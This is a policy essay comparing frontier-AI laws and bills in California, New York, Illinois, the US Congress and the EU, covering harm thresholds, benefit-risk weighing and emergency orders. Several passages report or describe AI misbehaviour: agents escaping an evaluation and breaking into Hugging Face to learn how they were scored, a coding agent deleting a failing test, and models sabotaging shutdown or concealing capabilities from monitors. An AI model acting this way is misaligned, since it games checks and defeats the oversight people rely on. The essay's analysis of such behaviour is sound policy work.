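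Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 was to take effect on January 1, 2026.

New York went through the same change in a few months. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also banned deploying frontier models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The act defined critical harm as 100 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damages. Governor Hochul signed it in December but complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*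 (2026) reports that she signed amendments on March 27, 2026, to align the act with California's. The original text was due to take effect on March 19, so the ban was in force for eight days at most.

The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses California's definition and contains no ban. An event now needs fewer casualties to count as a catastrophe in New York, but a finding that a model could cause one has much weaker legal consequences than before.

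Illinois is the latest state to act, with Governor Pritzker signing its law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor would check whether the company had met the law's transparency requirements and followed good internal controls, but would have no power to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

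| Text | Status in December 2026 | Casualties | Damage | Does the definition block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million or more | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, original | Replaced in March 2026 | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | Law, in force | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No, transparency duties only |
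| RAISE Act, amended | Law, in force from January 1, 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No, transparency duties only |
| Illinois law | Law, in force from January 1, 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No, transparency duties only |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Only through an emergency order |

New York's law does set one condition for operating. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. The penalty is $1,000 a day until the developer files the statement. The Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act have similar conditions, and none of these conditions depends on how dangerous the model is.

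A company's own safety framework may rule out a release, and in all three states a large developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty, up to $1 million in California. But the company can rewrite the framework. Under SB 53, it has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this is too weak, and that a duty not to release unreasonably risky models would give the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. The group has a point about recourse. Hochul's complaint about specificity was also fair, because neither ban specified how likely a disaster had to be before the risk became unreasonable. A company that estimated a 1% chance of disaster would have had to guess whether it could release its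 model, and the Attorney General might have disagreed.

### Weighing benefits under the FRONTIER Act

The word "unreasonable" at least suggests a comparison, since few people would call a risk unreasonable without considering the benefits of taking it. SB 53's opening findings say that AI policy should balance the technology's benefits against its risks, but the statute doesn't require developers to do so. New York's legislators copied most of those findings but left out the sentence about balancing benefits and risks.

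The FRONTIER Act would make weighing benefits against harm a legal standard. Section 2 defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as safeguards that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed auditors would apply this standard to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would report at least every six months, identify any shortfall and recommend fixes. Their assessments would also cover models that developers use only internally.

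The natural way to compare uncertain benefits with uncertain harms is expected value. An auditor multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results on each side. If a model has possible benefits b₁, b₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂, and possible catastrophes h₁, h₂ with probabilities q₁, q₂, the safeguards are acceptable when

p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … > q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + …

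All of these numbers depend on the safeguards in place. Better safeguards should make the q's smaller, though they may also reduce the benefits by blocking legitimate uses.

Suppose the developer of the model that finds flaws in hospital software wants to offer it to the public for a year. (All the numbers are invented.) There is a 90% chance that hospitals use it to prevent attacks that would have killed 300 people and done $1 billion in damage. There is also a small chance that criminals use it to black out a large region for weeks, killing 10,000 people and doing $300 billion in damage. If each life is valued at $10 million, preventing the attacks would be worth $4 billion and the blackout would cost $400 billion. Testers first estimate the chance of the blackout at 1 in 200, then raise it to 1 in 100 after they discover a new way around the model's safeguards.

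| | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 90% × $4 billion = $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Chance of the blackout | 0.5% | 1% |
| Expected loss | 0.5% × $400 billion = $2 billion | 1% × $400 billion = $4 billion |
| Result | Acceptable, by $1.6 billion | Unacceptable, by $0.4 billion |

The answer changes at a probability of 0.9%. Just above or below that threshold, the chance that nothing terrible happens is about 99%, and no test of a model could reliably show which side it falls on. Nobody has a record of past AI-caused blackouts, so the estimate would rest on experts' judgment about how capable the model is, how many people would misuse it and how well grid operators would respond. Each tenth of a percentage point changes the expected loss by $400 million. An honest auditor would therefore report the break-even probability along with the best guess,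 so that readers could see how much room for error there was.

The bill lets auditors choose their own methods. To get a licence, an auditor would submit a plan with its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary for AI Security would decide whether the plan was adequate. Two licensed auditors with different methods could disagree about the same model, and because the developer hires the auditor, it might choose the more lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and by revoking an auditor's licence if the models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless the auditor shows that it identified the problem and the developer ignored an adequate fix. But it's hard to prove that an estimate of a rare event was wrong, because the blackout could happen even if the auditor had correctly estimated its chance at 1 in 200.

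Safeguards can change the result as much as new estimates do. If the developer adds a filter that stops 80% of the dangerous misuse but reduces the benefit to hospitals by 10%, the expected benefit under the revised estimate falls to $3.24 billion. The expected loss falls from $4 billion to $0.8 billion, so the model passes easily. Under the first estimate, the filter would have raised the net benefit from $1.6 billion to $2.84 billion, but the FRONTIER Act's definition did not require it because the benefits already outweighed the risk. A stricter standard would require every safeguard that increases the net benefit.

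The comparison also favours the developer, because every anticipated benefit counts, however small or widely spread, while a harm counts only if it meets the definition of catastrophic risk. For example, savings of $1 million at each of a thousand hospitals would count as a $1 billion benefit, but losses of the same size from separate attacks wouldn't count at all. The bill also doesn't define "benefits", so a developer might try to include its own profits. The Under Secretary could address some of these problems when setting minimum requirements for assessments.

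A cautious auditor would have some freedom too, because the bill requires auditors only to take probability and magnitude "into consideration", not to multiply them. An auditor could give extra weight to irreversible outcomes, and treat a 1% chance of losing $400 billion as worse than a certain loss of $4 billion, even though the expected losses are equal.

### Marginal risk

The blackout calculation left out what criminals could already do without the model. If they could get most of the same help elsewhere, keeping this model off the market would prevent very little harm. An auditor needs that baseline to measure marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds.

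The NTIA's 2024 report on open model weights, which President Biden commissioned by executive order, mainly assessed the extra danger that published weights create compared with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. It compared benefits in the same way. One reason for this method was fairness, since restricting open models makes little sense if closed models with a similar balance of risks and benefits remain unrestricted. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time and too little to rule out restrictions in the future, and it advised the government to keep monitoring the risk.

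In 2024, much of the debate was about what a model could tell someone, such as how to grow a pathogen, but by June 2026 the argument over Fable was about working exploit code. SB 53 and the laws that copy it have an exclusion for public information, but it applies only to "information that a frontier model outputs". If an AI agent itself carried out a cyberattack using methods from a public database, the exclusion would not obviously help its developer, because the harm would come from what the agent did.

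The baseline of already available information has also changed. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model, so the baseline included the output of smaller AI models. SB 53 requires the public source to be something "other than a foundation model", so Anthropic's main defence of Fable, that other models could write the same exploit, would fail under it.

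There is a good reason to leave other AI models out of the comparison. If developers could point to each other's models, the total danger could climb a long way even if each release added only a little. But leaving them out means the law may count a danger that a restriction cannot reduce. If anyone can download a model that gives the same help, withholding a new one protects nobody. This hardly matters for a disclosure duty, since the public may want to know about the danger anyway, but it matters much more when an official is deciding whether to suspend a model.

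The FRONTIER Act copies SB 53's exclusion but words the item on weapons differently. The state laws count "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the bill counts "assistance that is not publicly available" without saying that the public source must be something other than an AI model. A developer could argue that advice from any free chatbot is publicly available, which is the defence the exclusion was meant to prevent. The two phrases also cover different kinds of help. Patient, expert coaching through published methods might be "expert-level" and still, arguably, public, while an obscure technical tip that appears nowhere else would be "not publicly available" even if it took no great expertise.

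Measuring marginal risk also takes better experiments than legislators often have. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to find out how a non-expert might cause a pandemic. Within an hour they identified four candidate pathogens, methods for making them, and DNA companies that might not screen orders. The committee mentions no comparison group that had only a search engine, and without one the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added. The same analysis cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers reversed the settings of a drug-design AI system, and in six hours it proposed 40,000 possible chemical warfare agents, some of them new. The new molecules couldn't have been found in a library, so the system did add to the risk, but it was a specialised tool rather than a frontier model,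 and these laws would not apply to it.

The choice of baseline can also determine whether benefits outweigh risks. In the blackout example with the revised estimate, suppose an older, freely available model already creates a 0.8% chance of the blackout. The new model raises that to 1%, adding 0.2 percentage points, or $0.8 billion of expected loss. If an auditor compares that loss with the full $3.6 billion of benefits, the new model passes by $2.8 billion. But if hospitals can already get three quarters of those benefits from the older model, the new one adds only $0.9 billion, and the margin shrinks to $0.1 billion. The FRONTIER Act has marginal-risk conditions for harms but no matching condition for benefits, so a developer could claim credit for benefits that people would have had anyway.

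### Slow, dispersed and non-physical harms

Critics often object that casualty floors leave out much of what people fear from AI. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists job losses, market concentration, privacy violations, fake pornography and scams with cloned voices. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who warns that persuasive AI systems could erode people's ability to agree on basic facts and cooperate. A model that swung an election by deceiving millions of voters might cause no deaths or property damage. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people in separate homes over a year, even those deaths would fall outside the definition, because there would be no single incident and giving bad advice is not one of the listed acts.

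This has practical drawbacks even under a law that only requires transparency. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the statute. A safety engineer who found that a model was about to make small frauds much easier would have to look to other laws for protection.

Defenders of the floor can reply that these laws were never meant to deal with every harm. The duties in New York's statute add to those under other laws, so rules on fraud, privacy and elections still apply. SB 53 stops cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but doesn't mention their other powers. Blocking a model is also drastic because it takes the model away from everyone. When a harm builds up over years, officials usually have time to measure it and try something milder, but they get no second attempt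 once a pathogen is released.

That reply is persuasive for bans, though some slow changes are also hard to reverse, such as a company's ten-year dominance of a market or public distrust. The reply is much weaker for disclosure duties. Requiring a developer to publish what it knows about persuasion or fraud would use some staff time and take nothing away from users. Yet the states have used the high floor in laws that only require disclosure, where it was least needed. Legislators could set a low floor for reporting and a high one for restrictions. SB 1047's clause on "other grave harms" would have only partly solved the problem, because it still required a threat to public safety and security, and a manipulated election does not easily count as one. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no casualty figure and covers more kinds of harm.

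### Lives and money on one scale

A different objection to the benefit-risk standard is that nobody can subtract deaths from benefits. The blackout example shows why this matters in practice, since an auditor could get a preferred result by choosing how to measure harms and benefits. At a 1% chance of disaster and $10 million per life, the model failed, but it would pass if each life were worth more than about $12.4 million. A higher value of life favours release because most of the benefit in the example was lives saved, while most of the loss was property. Counting only lives favours release more strongly, with 270 expected lives saved against 100 expected deaths.

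The usual reply is that governments make this comparison all the time. US agencies put a value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, often around $10 million or somewhat more per death prevented. The harm definition also implies a value of about $20 million per casualty, because it treats 50 casualties and $1 billion as equally catastrophic. New York's original figures of 100 casualties and $1 billion implied $10 million. Refusing to compare would not avoid the trade-off, because a hospital without the model may lose patients to an attack that the model would have helped it prevent.

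The objection also has a moral side that these figures don't resolve. The patients who benefit and the people who die in the blackout are mostly different people. A patient who takes a new drug accepts its dangers for a chance at its benefits, but someone who freezes in a blackout because a stranger misused a chatbot never agreed to the risk. A sum of expected values treats the two cases alike. Legislators could respond by setting a maximum acceptable probability for the worst outcomes, whatever the benefits, and weighing benefits against harms only when the probability is below that limit. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such limit, so large enough expected benefits could justify almost any risk.

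Auditors could at least report lives, dollars and probabilities separately. For the flaw-finding model, they might write that release is expected to save 270 lives and avoid $0.9 billion in damage, but carries a 1% chance of losing 10,000 lives and $300 billion. Officials and the public could then openly debate the value of a life. The bill would permit such a report but not require it. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations demanded more, an auditor could satisfy the definition simply by stating that the benefits outweigh the risk.

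## How near the harm must be before a government can act

A law that lets officials restrict a model has to settle how near a harm must be before they can act. An auditor's estimate that a blackout has a 1% chance of happening doesn't show whether it might come next week or in five years. American drafters have tried three triggers. Some bills let officials act on a foreseen danger, such as when a test shows that a model could help someone build a weapon. Others require that the danger be imminent or that an incident has already happened. Officials who wait have better evidence and make fewer mistakes, but they can prevent less of the harm.

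### Foreseen dangers and the Senate talks

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, and New York's short-lived ban both used the earliest trigger. They prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", whether the harm might come in a week or in three years. The export regulation behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic also sets no limit on how far off the harm can be.

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal bill that seemed to take the same approach. Their draft would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The government could block certain models it considered unsafe, and companies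 could challenge the decision in federal court. Rozen's follow-up for Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products.

A duty of care usually depends on what a careful company would have foreseen, so a developer could breach it long before anyone was in danger. The senators had published no text, and Rozen's sources did not explain whether a breach alone would let officials block a model or whether they would also have to show that harm was near. The sources were Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, any of whom might have wanted to sway the outcome.

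*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The blocking power may have been part of the reason. According to a Newsquawk summary of reporting by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, Anthropic objected to an ongoing "injunction power" for the Commerce Department.

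### What "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of a very large harm. Read literally, then, the definition requires only the chance to be present or impending, and the harm itself could be some way off. For example, if the model that finds flaws in hospital software is running on its developer's servers today, and a gang could plausibly use it for a deadly attack in two years, the risk of that attack is arguably already present.

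A court might reject that reading because it would make "imminent" nearly redundant, which judges usually try to avoid. Another clause suggests a middle position. The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. The drafters evidently thought that some imminent risks would leave time for both steps, so "imminent" seems to mean days or weeks rather than hours. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated period, such as 90 days. It could also define imminence by how much time is left before a restriction would no longer work.

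### How an order would run under section 8

Section 8 applies to a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment. The Secretary could therefore halt a training run or stop a company from using a model it had never released.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the principal reasons for it. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, a technical assessment applying those methods must come first. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so officials have a small incentive not to, because the Secretary could avoid the assessment by publishing none.

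Each order must describe the conduct that creates the danger, the restrictions, a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting the restrictions. Members of Congress had to ask Secretary Lutnick for such criteria in June. An order must also describe any fix that would remove the danger, but the Secretary doesn't have to wait for the developer to try it. Orders can be limited to certain users or uses. For example, the Secretary could stop anonymous accounts from running the model's exploit code and change nothing else. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to choose the narrowest restriction that would work.

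Every restriction would begin with a provisional order, because the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one on much the same conduct is in effect. A provisional order needs no technical assessment. A developer could shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing quickly. If the Secretary serves an order on March 1 and the developer asks for a hearing the next day, the Secretary must rule by April 1, and the order lapses a week after the ruling unless a final order replaces it. If the developer waits until March 11, the last day allowed, the ruling could come on April 10, and the order could run until April 15.

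A Secretary would gain little by failing to rule. Without a ruling, the Secretary could not issue a final order, and the provisional order would lapse after 45 days. The Secretary could not then issue another provisional order on the same facts.

At the hearing, the developer would see all the information the Secretary relied on. Anthropic said in June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, so this would be a large improvement for a company in its position. The clause has no exception for classified material, so officials would probably resist it. Officials would still have some advantages, since the Secretary may choose the hearing officer and has to show only "adequate evidence", which is undefined.

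The Secretary can renew a 90-day final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. A developer can apply to have an order lifted because the danger has passed or because the developer has met the order's stated criteria. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, but can summarily refuse a repeat application that offers no new facts.

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift them, and explain any redactions, but this requirement does not cover provisional orders. Congressional committees would receive a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the restriction could last more than six weeks before the public saw any reasons for it.

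The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful, so the judge asks whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly, not whether the judge would have decided the same way. Someone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

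If officials bypassed section 8 and used other means to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could sue. But officials could cite a different ground. In his June letter, Lutnick cited possible use by foreign military intelligence. Another Secretary could send the same letter and argue that section 8 did not apply. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that officials had acted, at least in substantial part, because they feared a catastrophe.

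### Anthropic's draft puts a judge first

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed this. The draft has not been introduced and has no legal force. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a risk would have to be both foreseeable and imminent before the government could act. The risk would also have to meet the usual figures of 50 people or $1 billion, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

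Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who decides first. A FRONTIER Act order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it, and a court may review it weeks later. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. In the case of the hospital model, this includes the harm to hospitals that would lose it, which section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to consider. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects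 that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He is right about the imbalance, but it may matter less than it appears to, because a judge who had already found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths would be unlikely to overlook it when weighing the developer's lost sales.

Delay seems a more serious problem. If criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals, the department would need time to assemble a detailed case, and the developer would want time to answer it. Judges can act within a day in an emergency, but those cases rarely require them to evaluate exploit code. Congress could let the department suspend access to a model for perhaps a week while a judge considered the petition. Officials could then stop an attack in progress, and a politically motivated restriction would not last long without the judge's approval.

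Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold for government action, since a government order led it to shut off its two most advanced models in June. That month, it had also asked Congress to give the government power to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the October draft translated those ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The proposals are formally compatible, but a power to block deployments is much less useful if the department can rarely meet the conditions for using it.

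Both critics are policy advocates. Calvin's group campaigns for AI safety laws, and Hashim argues for stronger federal rules than the FRONTIER Act's. Hashim still seems right that the draft arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it would remove other ways of stopping one, including state court action on catastrophic-risk grounds. Cimino has conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

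Noticing an imminent danger in time also depends on the evaluators. Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour reporting deadline as the FRONTIER Act, but it would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Evaluators hired on those terms would probably find fewer imminent dangers to report.

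### The AI Kill Switch Act waits for an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would make officials wait longest. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, so a dangerous model that hasn't done anything yet is not enough. The incident need not be catastrophic. Lieu's announcement differs from the bill on both points, describing a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

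A covered incident can take four forms. A model might sabotage or interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down. It might cause at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage by doing something its developer or operator did not intend. It might conceal a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth form is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

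The threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million applies only to unintended conduct. It is far lower than the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and the harm does not have to arise from a single incident. Ten deaths in separate homes from a chatbot's bad medical advice might therefore meet it. "Economic damages" would probably also include lost sales, which property damage may not.

The other forms require no minimum level of harm. If a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program and it deletes the failing test instead, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. This happens often and is usually harmless. Companies would have to report each covered incident within 15 days, so they would either send the department many trivial reports or adopt their own narrow reading. Officials would also find it hard to establish that a model concealed an "intention", because they would have to infer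 the intention from logs.

With a trigger this wide, the main protection against overreaction is the rule that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The Secretary could order the company to suspend certain accounts, end all user access or shut the system down. Under the bill, the department must also consider requiring companies to maintain milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Companies would build these to respond to a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary could still issue an order only after an incident had happened.

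A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force while it waited. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days, so it could reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, which bars most challenges to a provisional order. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders and no criteria for lifting them. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

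| Text | Status in December 2026 | What must be shown | When a court comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unpublished | That the model is unsafe, on terms still under negotiation | After the government's decision |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Anthropic's draft | Company proposal | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the casualty or damage figures | Before any restriction |
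| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | That a covered incident has occurred | Within 60 days of an order, if the company petitions |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the test environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. Congressman Ted Lieu announced the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to this incident, so one would expect the incident to meet the Act's conditions for government action.

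The bill counts an incident as a loss of control only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Most people would call the agents' attack on Hugging Face a loss of control, but OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test because the evaluation was still running. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". Hugging Face's live servers were outside any such environment, and nobody there had agreed to take part.

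The government probably has the better argument. The exclusion presumably exists so that companies can provoke bad behaviour safely, and in this case the behaviour spread beyond the test environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and it repeats the exclusion in its definition of loss of control, so a judge could not easily dismiss the exclusion as a drafting error. The drafters may not have been thinking of the break-in, because the text is dated July 13, ten days before the bill was introduced. They could fix the exclusion by limiting it to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

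The bill might also not apply here because it covers a company only if the technology brought in at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The announcement identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026. If "such technology" means that model alone, it had no revenue in 2025, and every new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release. A court would more likely count the company's large models together, but the text does not require this.

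If the trigger did apply, shutting down ChatGPT for the public would be a disproportionate response to an escape from a test. A proportionate order might require OpenAI to disconnect the agents, preserve the records and keep similar evaluations offline until it repaired the test environment. The attack might well be over by the time OpenAI reported the incident, so the order would mainly help prevent another one.

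Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no exclusion for testing, and the Act's power over internal use would reach agents in an evaluation. The dangers it lists include a cyberattack without human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The size of the harm would be harder to establish, because the Secretary would have to find a risk that met the bill's casualty or damage threshold. Such a risk is conceivable, since many companies download models from Hugging Face and an intruder who tampered with the files could spread harmful code widely. But the agents were mostly trying to learn how a test was scored, which is not strong evidence that they could cause a billion-dollar disaster.

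Anthropic's draft would set much the same threshold and add a court petition. Hashim does credit the draft with useful provisions on containment failures. Anthropic later reported cybersecurity breaches by some of its own models, according to CFO Dive, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Such a near miss is good evidence that a developer's controls are weak, but not that a catastrophe is approaching. A law could let it trigger mild measures, such as pausing the agents involved until an outside evaluator has checked the repairs.

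### Released weights and the risk of speculation

Waiting until harm is imminent works worst for open-weight models, because a restriction is effective only before the weights are published, when disaster is rarely close and may be a year away. After publication, a criminal group would still have to download the model, strip out its safeguards, learn to use it and plan an attack, which could take months. By then, thousands of people might have copies that no order to the developer could reach. A law that allows restrictions only after an incident would act even later. The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover a developer that only published weights at all, because its definition of a covered company requires a programming interface, hosted service or similar mechanism.

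The opposing argument is that officials who act a year ahead are guessing, because they have to predict who will use a model, what those people will attempt and whether other tools would work just as well for them. In June, the government and Anthropic could not agree on whether a jailbreak that researchers had already demonstrated added any danger. A prediction about next year would be harder to test and easier to use against a company that officials disliked.

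Testing for rare dangers also produces many false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 50 new models would enable a catastrophe costing $10 billion, and that a test before release catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. Among 50 models, the test would flag on average 0.9 dangerous ones and 4.9 harmless ones. If officials held up every flagged model, they would delay more than five harmless ones for each dangerous one they stopped.

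Whether that is acceptable depends on what waiting would achieve. Suppose each delay costs $500 million and gives the developer time to remove the danger. Officials who waited until the danger was imminent could still prevent 80% of the expected loss from a hosted model by shutting off access, but almost none of the loss from a model with open weights. The table leaves out the cost of mistakenly finding that a danger is imminent.

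| | 50 open-weight models | 50 hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented by acting before release | 90% × $10 billion = $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Loss prevented by waiting for imminence | About $0 | 80% × $10 billion = $8 billion |
| Extra loss prevented by acting early | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of the delays | 5.8 × $500 million = $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Better trigger | Foreseen danger, by $6.1 billion | Imminent danger, by $1.9 billion |

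The argument about speculation is therefore strong for hosted models and weaker for open weights. It can still hold for open weights if dangerous models are rare enough. If only one model in 200 were dangerous, the same test would flag about 21 models for each catastrophe that might occur, and the delays would cost $10.4 billion to prevent $9 billion in losses. Nobody knows how rare dangerous models are, and the rate probably changes as models improve.

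A narrower restriction would help more than a better estimate of the rate. If officials stopped a developer only from publishing the weights and left the hosted version open, each delay might cost $100 million instead of $500 million. Even with one dangerous model in 200, the delays would cost about $2.1 billion, well below the $9 billion in prevented losses. Some users would lose more than others, particularly researchers who need to study the weights and hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside server.

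The FRONTIER Act already permits an order of this kind, since the Secretary can restrict particular "means or channels of access". It also lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, which calls for a new risk assessment, so an auditor might learn of a planned release beforehand. Whether the Secretary could then stop the release depends on whether "imminent" describes the risk or the harm. If it describes the risk, the Secretary could act on Thursday to stop a release planned for Friday, because the risk would already be impending. If it describes the harm, the Secretary would have to wait until people already had the weights.

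## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act: a general definition with a list

The FRONTIER Act would make the US government's power depend on casualty and damage figures, and the AI Kill Switch Act would make it depend on an incident. The EU AI Act, which is already law, requires neither. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, act against a model that poses a "systemic risk", which the Act defines in general words, without numbers. A separate Code of Practice names four systemic risks that every company signing it must assess, but the Commission isn't limited to acting on those four.

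### The definition, phrase by phrase

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) closely examines the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The definition begins with "risk", which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). A small chance of a pandemic and a near certainty of widespread fraud could therefore both qualify. The Act sets no minimum for either probability or severity.

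The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. "Specific" is the hardest word in the definition to interpret. If it covered only dangers unique to frontier models, almost nothing would count, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. But almost any risk would count if it only had to come from an ability that frontier models have, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues choose a middle reading, in which a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. They would prefer broader wording, but they think this reading best fits the Act's definition of risk as a matter of degree and a recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) that describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities.

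On that reading, the definition contains a marginal-risk condition that favours developers more than California's does. SB 53 does not let a developer point to what other AI models can do, whereas the EU definition uses less advanced models as its baseline. A risk that is about as high in those models is therefore not systemic, however large it is. Anthropic defended Fable by arguing that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that defence would have a better chance in Europe.

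The definition also requires "a significant impact on the Union market". The phrase may come from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise national rules so that its internal market works. A pandemic or a long blackout would affect the market, so the phrase matters mainly for harms to rights or democracy. If someone used a model to swing a national election by spreading lies, its developer could argue that no market had suffered. Hacker and colleagues argue that fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the EU market, so harm to them should count. They concede that the wording isn't conclusive, because it seems to require a separate market impact.

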